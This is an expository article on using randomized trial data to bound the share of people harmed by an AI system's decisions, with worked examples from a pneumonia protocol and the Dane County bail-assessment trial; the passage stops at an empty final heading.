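# Bounding how often an AI system's decisions cause harm, using trial data

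## What does it mean to say that an AI system's decision caused harm?

In statistics, an AI system's decision harms a person if the person does badly with it and would have done well without it. Nobody can check this for any one person, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Randomized trials come closest, by assigning people at random to either the AI system or the usual arrangement. Comparing the two groups puts bounds on how many people the system made worse off, but doesn't give the exact number.

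Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. An AI system reads his record and selects antibiotic A, the doctor prescribes it, and ten days later the man is in intensive care. His family will ask whether the AI caused his decline. The hospital's managers are more likely to ask whether patients do better on average with the system than without it. A regulator might want to know how many patients the system makes worse off, regardless of its average effect. These questions can have very different answers. For example, a system may help patients on average but harm a sizeable minority, and still have had nothing to do with this man's decline.

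Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, sort the research literature along the same lines. Some studies treat harm as a negative average effect, some try to determine whether a treatment caused a bad outcome that has already happened, and some try to predict how often a treatment will leave individuals worse off.

Trial results usually come as averages. A randomized trial of more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK compared usual care with PETRUSHKA, an AI tool that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. According to the University of Oxford press release *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), patients who used the tool were around 40 per cent less likely to stop taking their drug within eight weeks. This is evidence that the tool helps on average, but some patients who stopped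 taking the drug they chose with the tool might have stayed on the one their doctor would have picked without it.

A trial that finds no average difference also leaves open whether some patients were harmed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial of a generative AI tool with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The university calls the tool safe and reports no statistically significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. If "safe" means that the tool made nobody worse off, this result doesn't establish that, because gains for some patients could have offset losses for others.

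### Potential outcomes and four types of person

To make the definition exact, statisticians assign every person two potential outcomes. Y = 1 denotes the bad outcome (for the man with pneumonia, intensive care) and Y = 0 its absence. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the AI system, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have under the comparator, which is whatever would have taken the AI's place, such as an unaided doctor or a fixed protocol. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) traces the model to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and the name to Donald Rubin. It also notes that the model treats both outcomes as present from the start, like age or blood type, and that the treatment only determines which one is observed.

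With two outcomes and two possible values for each, there are four types of person.

| Type | With the AI, Y(1) | Under the comparator, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 1 (bad) | 0 (good) |
| Helped | 0 (good) | 1 (bad) |
| Well either way | 0 (good) | 0 (good) |
| Ill either way | 1 (bad) | 1 (bad) |

The man with pneumonia had the AI and did badly, so his Y(1) is 1. Either the AI harmed him or he would have become that ill anyway. Which is true depends on his Y(0), which can never be observed because he took antibiotic A. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) gives this obstacle its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, which means that only one potential outcome per person can ever be observed.

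### The harm rate, the benefit rate and the probability of causation

The harm rate, H, is the share of people of the harmed type. The benefit rate, B, is the share of the helped type. Neither is visible in a trial, but both have a simple relation to what is. Let p1 be the frequency of the bad outcome if everybody had the AI, and p0 its frequency if everybody had the comparator. The people who do badly with the AI are those whom it harms plus those who are ill either way. The people who do badly under the comparator are those whom the AI would have helped plus, again, those who are ill either way. In symbols:

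p1 = H + (share ill either way)

p0 = B + (share ill either way)

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the people who are ill either way and leaves

p0 − p1 = B − H.

The left side is the net benefit, which is how much the AI reduces the frequency of bad outcomes on average. This average effect determines the difference between benefit and harm, but not the size of either. A net benefit of 6 in 100 could mean that the AI helps 6 people and harms nobody, or that it helps 20 and harms 14.

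The family's question needs a different quantity. The probability of causation is the probability that a person who had the AI and the bad outcome would have escaped that outcome under the comparator. Its numerator is the same as that of the harm rate, and its denominator is smaller, because it counts only people who did badly with the AI:

probability of causation = H / p1.

This holds for a given patient only if he is similar enough to the people in the trial that their frequencies are also his probabilities, which is a strong condition.

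*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses a headache to show why it is harder to judge whether a past decision caused an outcome than to decide what to do next. In its invented trial, 30 of 100 people recover with aspirin and 12 of 100 recover without it. Ann, who has a headache, can treat those figures as her own chances, and they are all she needs to decide to take the aspirin. Suppose she takes it, the headache goes away, and she wonders whether the aspirin was responsible. She already knows that she took it and recovered, so there is no unknown event left for the percentages to predict. Whether the aspirin caused her recovery depends on whether she would have recovered without it, which she will never see.

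Each of these quantities goes by several names. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus 2022) calls the harm rate the "fraction negatively affected", and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) calls it the "treatment harm rate". *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2000) uses a general term, the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", which becomes the harm rate when the outcome is a bad one, and calls the probability of causation the "probability of necessity". Epidemiologists often calculate an "attributable fraction" from the ratio of p1 to p0 and read it as a probability of causation. Tian and Pearl consider that label a misnomer, since the figure equals the probability of causation only under extra assumptions that few authors state. Lawyers distinguish general causation from specific causation. A plaintiff has to prove both that the exposure can cause the injury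 in anyone and that it did so in the plaintiff's own case (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, *Differential Etiology*). Kallus writes 1 for the good outcome, and Dawid and colleagues write 1 for recovery, so the zeros and ones in their formulas are swapped from those used here.

### What randomization shows and what it leaves hidden

In a trial, p1 and p0 are called the arm risks, and each is estimated from a different group of people. If three conditions hold, we can use the recorded frequencies to draw conclusions about potential outcomes.

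Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the treatment the patient actually received. For a patient in the AI arm, the recorded Y is that patient's Y(1). Consistency fails when one label covers several treatments. Hoogland and colleagues give the example of a drug arm in which starting times, doses and durations vary widely. The same problem arises in an AI arm if the developer replaces the model halfway through the trial, because "with the AI" then refers to two systems and a patient may have a different Y(1) for each.

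A second condition, no interference, requires that one person's potential outcomes do not depend on what other people in the trial receive. Infectious disease is the standard exception. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on trial endpoints, defends the assumption even for such diseases if the trial enrols only a small fraction of the people at risk. An AI system that assigns scarce intensive-care beds would violate the assumption more directly, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to others.

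The comparison also depends on exchangeability between the arms. Greenland and Robins call two groups exchangeable if their outcomes would be the same whenever they had the same treatment. Here, that means the AI arm would have had the same frequency of bad outcomes as the comparator arm if it had received the comparator, and vice versa. Randomization is meant to make the arms exchangeable, but it does not guarantee this in any particular trial, because chance can put more old people in one arm than in the other. Greenland and Robins insist that such an imbalance distorts the comparison just as it would in a study without randomization. But randomization ensures that large imbalances become less probable as the arms grow, so confidence limits can account for them.

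Given these conditions, the AI arm yields p1 in two steps. By consistency, the frequency of the bad outcome in that arm is the frequency of Y(1) = 1 there. By exchangeability, this is also the frequency of Y(1) = 1 among all the trial's patients, apart from chance variation. The same two steps yield p0 from the comparator arm.

A trial can't count the patients who were harmed, because that requires knowing both Y(1) and Y(0) for each patient. Randomization assigns each patient to only one arm, so the AI arm supplies values of Y(1), the comparator arm supplies values of Y(0), and no patient contributes both.

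In an example from Kallus, one fair coin decides Y(1) for each person and a second, independent fair coin decides Y(0). Each of the four types then makes up a quarter of the population. Half the people do badly with the AI and half do badly without it, so the average effect is zero, yet the AI harms one person in four. Each arm of the trial would have the same outcome rates under two other arrangements of the coins. If a single coin decides both outcomes, the AI changes nothing for anyone, and if Y(0) is always the opposite of Y(1), the AI changes the outcome for everyone.

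| How the outcomes pair up | p1 | p0 | Harm rate | Benefit rate | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin decides both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Always opposite faces | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A bigger trial would not help to choose between the rows. Kallus proves that even unlimited data cannot determine the harm rate, except in degenerate cases where the outcome in one of the arms is certain for people with given recorded characteristics. For instance, if nobody does badly under the comparator, the AI harms everyone who does badly with it. In all other cases, the arm risks confine H to a range.

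The man with pneumonia never had the comparator, and perhaps there is no fact about how he would have fared with it, only a chance. Dawid and colleagues wonder whether a statement about what would have happened has a definite truth value at all. Greenland and Robins reply that the model does not require fixed outcomes, since each person can instead have a probability of doing badly under each option. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that models with irreducibly random outcomes allow exactly the same pairings of Y(1) and Y(0) as models in which everything is fixed in advance, so any limits that rest on the trial data alone do not change. In their account, the row with two independent coins is naturally read as describing patients who do not differ from one another in any hidden respect and whose outcomes are pure chance.

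### Harm compared with what?

Whether the AI's decision caused harm depends on the comparator, because the comparator determines Y(0). Suppose that the hospital's old protocol gave antibiotic B to every patient with pneumonia, and that the man would have recovered on B. Compared with the protocol, the AI harmed him. Suppose also that the doctor on duty would have prescribed antibiotic C without the AI, and that the man would have ended up in intensive care on C as well. Compared with the unaided doctor, the AI did him no harm. Both verdicts are correct, because they compare the same outcome with different alternatives.

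Dawid and colleagues call the alternative to the action taken the "counterfactual foil" and point out that there are many possible foils. Instead of taking two aspirins, Ann might have taken none, or three, or paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The question of whether the two aspirins cured her has no definite answer until we specify which alternative we mean.

The choice of comparison also makes a large difference for whole populations, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* with an invented tuberculosis example. They define harm relative to the existing standard of care, though they would rather judge treatments by their average utility. They rank six outcomes from death, the worst, to a cure without side effects, and a treatment harms a patient if it leaves the patient lower in the ranking than the alternative would have. Without treatment,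 one-sixth of patients die and five-sixths keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with an infection that resists even strong drugs. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave five-sixths with an infection that resists only weak drugs.

The weak antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with strong antibiotics, and between two-thirds and five-sixths compared with no treatment. In the second comparison, five-sixths of patients end up with a resistant infection, which ranks below a latent one. At most one-sixth of patients are better off with a resistant infection, because they would otherwise have died. The two harm rates differ only because the comparator differs. For an AI system in a randomized trial, the comparator is whatever the other arm received, and the harm rate is relative to that.

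## What can a randomized trial alone say about the harm rate?

A randomized trial limits the harm rate to a range, calculated from the risks in its two arms. This range is usually too wide to show whether the AI harmed many people or none.

Suppose a hospital runs a trial in which a fixed protocol chooses the treatment for pneumonia patients in the comparator arm, and an AI system chooses it in the other arm. The bad outcome is admission to intensive care. Out of every 10,000 patients, 1,000 are admitted under the protocol and 800 with the AI, so p0 is 10% and p1 is 8%. Assume both arms are large enough that we can ignore sampling error. The AI then prevents a net 200 admissions per 10,000 patients, but the hospital also wants to know how many patients are admitted with the AI who would have avoided intensive care under the protocol.

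### Deriving the limits

The four types of person from the previous section fit into a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Good under the protocol, Y(0) = 0 | Bad under the protocol, Y(0) = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad with the AI, Y(1) = 1 | H (harmed) | ill either way | p1 |
| Good with the AI, Y(1) = 0 | well either way | B (helped) | 1 − p1 |
| Total | 1 − p0 | p0 | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals on the right and at the bottom, but none of the four shares inside. Those shares are closely tied together, though. Because each row and column has a known total, choosing a value for H determines the other three:

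share ill either way = p1 − H

B = p0 − p1 + H

share well either way = 1 − p0 − H

*Starting Small* (2024), a paper on experiments that put safety before efficacy, also writes the table with one free cell and three that follow from it.

No share of a population can be negative. Applied to the four cells in turn, this rule says that H is at least 0, at most p1, at least p1 − p0 and at most 1 − p0. Together, the four conditions give

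max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ H ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Everyone the AI harmed had a bad outcome with it, so H can't exceed p1. They would all have had good outcomes under the protocol, so H can't exceed 1 − p0 either. If the rate of bad outcomes is higher in the AI arm than in the protocol arm, the AI must have harmed at least enough people to account for the difference, so H is at least p1 − p0.

These limits are sharp, meaning that no narrower limits follow from p1 and p0. If we pick any H between the two ends and fill in the other cells with the three formulas above, all four shares are zero or more, they add up to 1, and the rows and columns have the right totals. So for every H in the range, some possible population would have produced exactly the trial's results.

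For the hospital, the harm rate is at least max(0, 8% − 10%) = 0 and at most min(8%, 90%) = 8%. The table below gives the cell values at both limits and for the case where a patient's outcome under the protocol gives no information about the same patient's outcome with the AI.

| Per 10,000 patients | Least harm | Y(1) and Y(0) independent | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 0 | 720 | 800 |
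| Ill either way | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Helped | 200 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Well either way | 9,000 | 8,280 | 8,200 |
| Total bad with the AI | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Total bad under the protocol | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The trial would give the same result whichever of the three columns is true. In the first, the AI caused no intensive care admissions and prevented 200. In the last, it caused every bad outcome in its arm, but also rescued all 1,000 patients who would have done badly under the protocol.

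*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) cautions that populations reach the ends of the range only under extreme conditions. Here, the upper end, shown in the last column, requires that no patient would need intensive care under both treatments, which is hard to believe of pneumonia. The middle column, which assumes independence, doesn't require this and still has 720 patients harmed, 90% of the maximum. A doctor could reasonably object that independence is unrealistic too, because frail patients tend to do badly on any treatment, but that objection relies on medical knowledge and not on the trial's totals. The totals also don't show how often the AI picked the same treatment as the protocol, or how ill the patients were to begin with.

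The limits are a case of the Fréchet inequalities, which Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935 and George Boole's work had already implied. If we know the separate probabilities of two events, the probability that both happen is at most the smaller of the two, and at least their sum minus 1 (or zero, if that is larger). Here, one event is doing badly with the AI, with probability p1, and the other is doing well with the comparator, with probability 1 − p0. The AI harms a person when both are true of that person. The lower limit on the harm rate is therefore p1 + (1 − p0) − 1 = p1 − p0, or zero if that is larger.

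Tian and Pearl derived the same limits in 2000 using linear programming, a more general method. They treated the shares of the different types of person as unknowns, wrote equations for what the data imply about them, and had a computer program find the smallest and largest values that the equations permit. Since the search covers every solution, the limits are sharp. The algebra above is enough for a trial alone, but linear programming is more useful when researchers combine a trial with records of people who chose their own treatment, because this adds unknowns and equations.

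### What moves the limits

The same formula gives quite different ranges for other arm risks.

| p0 (comparator) | p1 (AI) | Lowest possible H | Highest possible H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| 8% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 0 | 10% |

The lower limit is above zero only in the second row, which is also the only row where the AI does harm on average. In general, for a yes-or-no outcome, the overall results of the two arms can prove that the AI harmed anyone only if the AI arm does worse than the comparator arm. Kallus found this with data from a French trial of job counselling for the unemployed. Moving people from privately run to publicly run counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work, so the arm results alone gave a lower limit of zero on the share of people whom the move would have kept from finding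 work.

Benefit is easier to prove than harm. Since B equals H plus the net benefit, the hospital's benefit rate is between 2% and 10%. The hospital can report that the AI kept at least 200 patients per 10,000 out of intensive care, but it can't tell from the trial whether the AI harmed anyone.

The upper limit is p1 whenever p1 and p0 add up to less than 1. This holds in every trial where fewer than half the patients in each arm do badly, and most serious outcomes are that uncommon. The comparator arm then does not affect the upper limit, so a hospital that only counted intensive-care admissions among its AI-treated patients, without running a trial, would get the same 8%.

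A limit of p1 can be useful if p1 is tiny. If 1 patient in 10,000 dies with the AI, then the AI can't have caused the death of more than 1 in 10,000. But as a share of the deaths, the limit is 100% however rare they are, which is why Tian and Pearl describe the upper limit on the probability of causation as "usually unity". The formula gives a lower limit than p1 only when bad outcomes are common. In the last row of the table, 80% of patients do badly with the AI, but only 10% would have done well under the comparator, so the AI can have harmed at most 10%.

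According to a formula in Kallus's proofs, the gap between the two limits equals the smallest of p1, 1 − p1, p0 and 1 − p0, so it is never more than 50 percentage points.

That formula does not include the number of patients. A trial of 400 patients gives rough estimates of p1 and p0, so both limits carry sampling error. A trial of four million would remove nearly all of that error, but H could still be anywhere between 0 and 8%, because we never observe both outcomes for the same patient. The benefit rate also stays uncertain within a range however large the trial is, a point that people often misunderstand, according to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023).

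### Ordered and continuous outcomes

Many trials record outcomes that have more than two possible values, such as the severity of a complication, blood pressure, or days in bed. Kallus extends the limits to all such outcomes. Here, the AI harms a person if it leaves them even slightly worse off on the scale than the comparator would have.

The lower limit on H comes from comparing the share of people in each arm who fall on the bad side of a cut-off on the scale. If that share is larger with the AI, the AI must have moved at least the excess share of people across the cut-off, so H is at least as large as the excess. The lower limit is the largest excess across all cut-offs.

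The upper limit on H is the smallest of a set of sums, one for each level on the scale. Each sum is the share of people who do worse than that level with the AI plus the share who would do better than it under the comparator. Everybody whom the AI harmed is in at least one of these groups, because a person in neither does at least as well with the AI as without it. H therefore can't exceed any of the sums. When the scale has only two levels, the sums are p1 and 1 − p0, and the limits are the ones derived above.

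Suppose the hospital also recorded whether each stay in intensive care was short or long, with these results:

| Per 10,000 patients | Protocol | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay in intensive care | 100 | 200 |
| Short stay in intensive care | 900 | 600 |
| No intensive care | 9,000 | 9,200 |

Total admissions are still 1,000 and 800, but there are 100 more long stays with the AI, so it must have harmed at least 100 patients per 10,000. The upper limit remains 800. Recording the outcome in more detail has raised the lower limit from zero to 1%, even though the AI reduces admissions overall. The newly detected harm could be to patients who would have had a short stay under the protocol but had a long one with the AI. With a yes-or-no outcome, these patients are recorded as ill either way.

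Whether the AI in this table does harm on average depends on how much worse a long stay is than a short one. If one long stay is as bad as two short ones, the total burden falls from 1,100 to 1,000 short-stay equivalents, but if it is as bad as five, the burden rises from 1,400 to 1,600. Mandel and Rodan (2026), in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, object to giving ordered categories numerical scores for this reason, since the choice of scores is often arbitrary and can change the result. The limits on H avoid the problem because they use only the order of the categories.

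With a yes-or-no outcome, the trial determines the difference between B and H exactly, but with three or more outcome levels it generally doesn't. In the table above, the AI could have harmed 100 patients and helped 200, a difference of 100, or harmed 800 and helped 1,000, a difference of 200. Mandel and Rodan add that the limits for ordered outcomes are often very far apart in real data, which makes them less useful in practice.

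Anyone who calculates these limits should also check which formula the software uses, because a version for treatment effects that Fan and Park published in 2010, and that many later studies adopted, gives a lower limit that is too low for outcomes with distinct levels. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) traces the error to a missing term for people whose outcome falls exactly on the cut-off. The general problem goes back to Kolmogorov, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) derives the yes-or-no limits as a special case of their result, and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) confirms that the two approaches agree.

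Their example has an outcome with three levels. With the treatment, 70% of people are at the lowest level, 10% at the middle and 20% at the highest. Without it, 30% are at the lowest, 20% at the middle and 50% at the highest. If higher is better, the treatment harms between 40% and 70% of people. The Fan and Park formula gives a lower limit of only 20%, so a study that relied on it would miss half of the provable harm. For a continuous measurement, the missing term is zero and both formulas give the same answer.

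With continuous outcomes, even tiny losses count as harm, so an AI could make almost everybody worse off even when the two arms look identical. In another of Zhang and Richardson's examples, restated here as a trial, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both arms. Suppose the AI lowers each person's score by one point, except for the 1% who would have scored lowest under the comparator, whom it raises into the top 1%. The spread of scores stays the same, but the harm rate is 99%. If the loss were a tenth of a point and the AI raised only the lowest 0.1%, the harm rate would be 99.9%. It can get as close to 100% as you like without reaching it. With a yes-or-no outcome, the harm rate can't exceed 50% when the arms are identical.

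Kallus's theorem partly addresses this problem because it also bounds the share of people who lose more than a chosen amount. In the example, counting only losses of more than 50 points lowers the upper limit to 50%. Researchers would have to choose the amount on medical or practical grounds, ideally before they see the results.

Trial data can leave a wide range of possible harm rates. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses an experiment with pawnshop customers to estimate how requiring a structured repayment plan affects borrowing costs. The share of borrowers for whom the plan fails to reduce costs could be as high as 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 75%. The confidence interval for the lower limit runs from 2% to 6%. Sampling error accounts for only a few points at each end, so a gap of more than 60 points would remain however many borrowers took part. The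 upper limit still implies that at least 28% of borrowers would save money under a compulsory plan, more than twice the share who choose such a plan for themselves.

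## What is being compared when the trial tests an AI system?

The previous section treated "with the AI" as a single treatment, but a hospital can use the same AI system in several ways. It might show the recommendations to doctors and let them decide, or carry out the AI's choices without asking a doctor. Each arrangement has its own harm rate, and a trial of one doesn't measure the harm rate of another. AI trials have an advantage over drug trials, because researchers can find out what the system would have recommended for every patient, including those treated without it. This can greatly lower the upper limit on harm.

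### Access, following and acting alone

Many trials of AI advice randomize whether doctors see the AI's recommendation. Doctors who see it then choose whether to follow it, so that choice isn't randomized. These trials also have no arm in which the AI acts alone. The pneumonia trial does have such an arm, in which the AI chooses the treatment and is compared with a fixed protocol.

Suppose the hospital now wants doctors to make the final choice. Without advice, they would follow the protocol, and the AI disagrees with the protocol for 2,000 of every 10,000 patients. When doctors see the AI's recommendation, they accept it for 1,200 of these patients and follow the protocol for the other 800. Suppose we could also see both potential outcomes for each patient, and the AI's choice would harm 30 of the 1,200 and 90 of the 800.

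| Treatment | Patients harmed | Out of | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving doctors access to the advice | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Following the advice against the protocol | 30 | 1,200 | 2.5% |
| Letting the AI act alone | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2% |

The doctors in this example are good at spotting bad advice, so access harms a quarter as many patients as the AI would harm by itself. If the doctors were worse at this, the 1,200 recommendations they accept could include all 120 harmful ones, and access would then do as much harm as the AI alone. Access could do even more harm if seeing the recommendation prompts some doctors to try a treatment that neither the AI nor the protocol would have chosen.

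The harm rate for following the AI's advice is the hardest of these to study, because doctors might follow the advice mainly for patients who aren't very ill and would do well on most treatments. Comparing these patients with those whose doctors rejected the advice would make the AI look safer than it is.

Average performance differs between these arrangements too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that humans working with AI did better on average than humans alone, but worse than humans alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

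### Running the AI silently

The hospital can find out what the AI would have decided for each patient in the protocol arm, though no trial can show how that patient would have fared with the AI. To do this, it runs the AI on every patient in that arm without showing anyone the result. Because the protocol is a fixed rule, staff can also work out what it would have chosen for each patient in the AI arm. They then know whether the two choices differ for every patient in both arms. A patient for whom they differ is a changed case.

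Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 patients are changed cases, and that 240 of those 2,000 end up in intensive care in the AI arm. To use this information, we need to assume that the AI affects the outcome only through the action taken, which is called the exclusion restriction. If this holds, a patient who gets the same antibiotic with or without the AI also has the same outcome, so an unchanged case cannot be a harmed case. Everyone the AI harmed must then be among the 240, and the upper limit on the harm rate falls from 8% to 2.4%.

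| Per 10,000 patients | Number | Intensive care with the AI | Intensive care under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cases | 2,000 | 240 | 440 |
| Unchanged cases | 8,000 | 560 | 560 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The upper limit on benefit also falls, from 10% of patients using the trial totals alone to 4.4%. Every patient the AI helped must be among the 440 whose treatment changed and who would have needed intensive care under the protocol. The lower limit on harm is still zero, because the AI did better than the protocol among the changed cases too.

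How much this helps depends on how often the AI departs from the comparator. If it copied the protocol for 99% of patients, it could harm at most the other 1%, however badly it chose for them.

The hospital has to log each recommendation when the AI makes it. Many AI systems are partly random, so they can recommend one antibiotic today and another tomorrow for the same medical record, and running the model again after the trial may give a recommendation that nobody acted on. Suppose there are only two antibiotics, and a second run gives a different answer for 1 patient in 20. About 12 of the 240 patients with bad outcomes in changed cases would then move to the unchanged group, and about 28 of the 560 would move the other way. The hospital would count 256 patients with bad outcomes in changed cases instead of 240. Worse, it would rule out harm to 12 patients whom the AI may well have harmed.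 In other data, the same mistake could push the upper limit below the true harm rate.

When the comparator is a person, we can no longer see which cases changed. We know what a doctor did after seeing the recommendation, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers could ask doctors to write down a decision before seeing the AI's, but that might make them think harder than usual or be reluctant to change their minds. The trial would then not test the advice as doctors would normally use it.

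### The Dane County bail trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin shows what researchers can still learn when a person makes the final decision. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The PSA is a simple scoring system that uses the person's age and nine factors about criminal history. A fixed formula combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either a signature bond, which requires no deposit for release before trial, or cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a specified sum first.

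*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomized whether the judge received the PSA at the person's first hearing. The judge made the decision in both arms, and the researchers knew the PSA's recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it. They analysed 1,891 first arrests from interim data covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, and describe the results as an illustration of their method.

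The counts below come from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), a longer preprint with the same title.

| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
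| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |

Judges' decisions matched the PSA in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they didn't, so most of the agreement would have occurred even if judges hadn't seen it. When a judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the PSA affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which is the exclusion restriction again. They base this on single-blinding, meaning that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge has seen the PSA. Randomization makes the two groups of cases comparable, and every case must have had some chance of being assigned to either arm. They also assume that a judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether the judge saw the PSA in earlier cases. To make this more credible, they used only first arrests.

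They then judge each decision by what the person would do on a signature bond. A signature bond is a mistake (a false negative) if the person then commits a new crime. Cash bail is a mistake (a false positive) if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Their notation can confuse readers because Y(0) means the outcome on a signature bond, not the outcome without the AI.

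False positives are impossible to observe, because once the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes we see.

Randomization solves part of the problem. Apart from chance, the same share of people in each arm would commit no new crime if given a signature bond. That share has a visible part, the people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime, and a hidden part, the people who got cash bail unnecessarily (the false positives). If the visible part is 2 percentage points smaller when judges see the PSA, the hidden part must be 2 points larger. So the trial data show how much the PSA changes the rate of false positives, though not the rate in either arm. (The published paper has a sign reversed in this step, but its theorem is correct.)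 Since false negatives are visible in both arms, the data also show the difference in the overall rate of mistakes.

The trial can provide only bounds for the PSA acting alone, because no arm tested it. The uncertainty comes from people for whom the PSA recommends a signature bond but the judge sets cash bail. If the PSA had decided, each of them would have either added one false negative or removed one false positive, and we can't tell which. These people make up 7.4% of cases in the arm where judges saw the PSA. Each could change the difference in mistakes by one in either direction, so the bounds on that difference are at most about 15 percentage points apart. The bounds narrow as the judge's decisions get closer to the PSA's recommendations.

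Seeing the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the judges' rate of mistakes. The PSA alone did worse than the judges. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often, while the differences in false negatives were generally not significant. Its overall rate of mistakes was significantly higher than the judges' for non-white arrestees and, in the preprint's analysis of violent crime, for arrestees as a whole.

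Whether to prefer the judge depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes of any kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge alone is better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. They find no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the data show the PSA alone to be better.

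The same method can test an AI that was not part of the trial, if researchers can run it on the trial's cases. The study did this with Llama 3, an open-source language model, set up so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Llama 3 also set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, although this result is weak evidence about newer models.

The researchers also looked for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. For new crimes, the best rule of the kind they considered would show it only when the scores for missing court and committing a new crime were fairly high and the PSA flagged a risk of violence. This rule would have cut the rate of mistakes by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

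### How much harm could the PSA have done?

None of this gives a harm rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only one potential outcome per person, the outcome under a signature bond, because using both would require stronger assumptions. But the table above can be used to bound the harm rate, which they don't do.

Suppose the bad outcome is a new crime. The PSA "harms" a person if that person commits a new crime when the judge sees the PSA but would not have done so if the judge hadn't seen it. This definition doesn't count unnecessary cash bail as harm, although the person who has to pay it may consider it harmful. Under the exclusion restriction, the PSA can harm only people whose bail decision it changes, so the harm rate can't exceed the share of decisions it changes.

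We can't see which decisions changed, but we can estimate how many did if we assume that judges who see the PSA change a decision only to match its recommendation. Each change then turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the share of decisions that changed equals the rise in agreement, which was 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Under this assumption, showing judges the PSA led at most 5.6% of people to commit a crime they otherwise wouldn't have, or 9.6% if we add two standard errors.

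Using the trial totals alone, the upper limit on harm would be about 25% for new crimes and 18% for missed court dates, because those are the shares of people in the study who had each outcome. Taking the changed decisions into account lowers both limits to 5.6%. It doesn't lower the limit for violent crime, because only 5% of people committed one, which is already below 5.6%.

But judges may not all behave this way. A judge who finds the PSA too harsh might react against it and become more lenient. If agreement fell in some group of cases, we would know that the assumption was false, but a rise in every group wouldn't prove it true. Judges set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. Without the assumption, these could be entirely different people, so the PSA could have changed up to about 51% of decisions. That limit doesn't help, because the totals already rule out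 a harm rate above about 25%.

If the PSA had made the decisions alone, it could have harmed up to 30.1% of people, because its recommendations differ from the unaided judge's decisions in 30.1% of cases. We can count these cases directly in the arm where judges didn't see the PSA, so this bound needs no assumption about how judges respond to it. If judges see the PSA and change their decisions only towards its recommendations, the bound is 5.6%.

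Both figures fall if we assume that cash bail never causes a new crime. Only people whom the PSA moved from cash bail to a signature bond could then be harmed. If the PSA acted alone, they would be 9.4% of people, because that is how often judges without the PSA set cash bail when it would recommend a signature bond. If it only advised judges, and they moved only towards its recommendation, they would be about 2%, because judges with the PSA still set cash bail against its recommendation in 7.4% of cases. The assumption is debatable, because a person who can't pay may lose a job while in jail and turn to crime later.

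### When unchanged cases can be harmed

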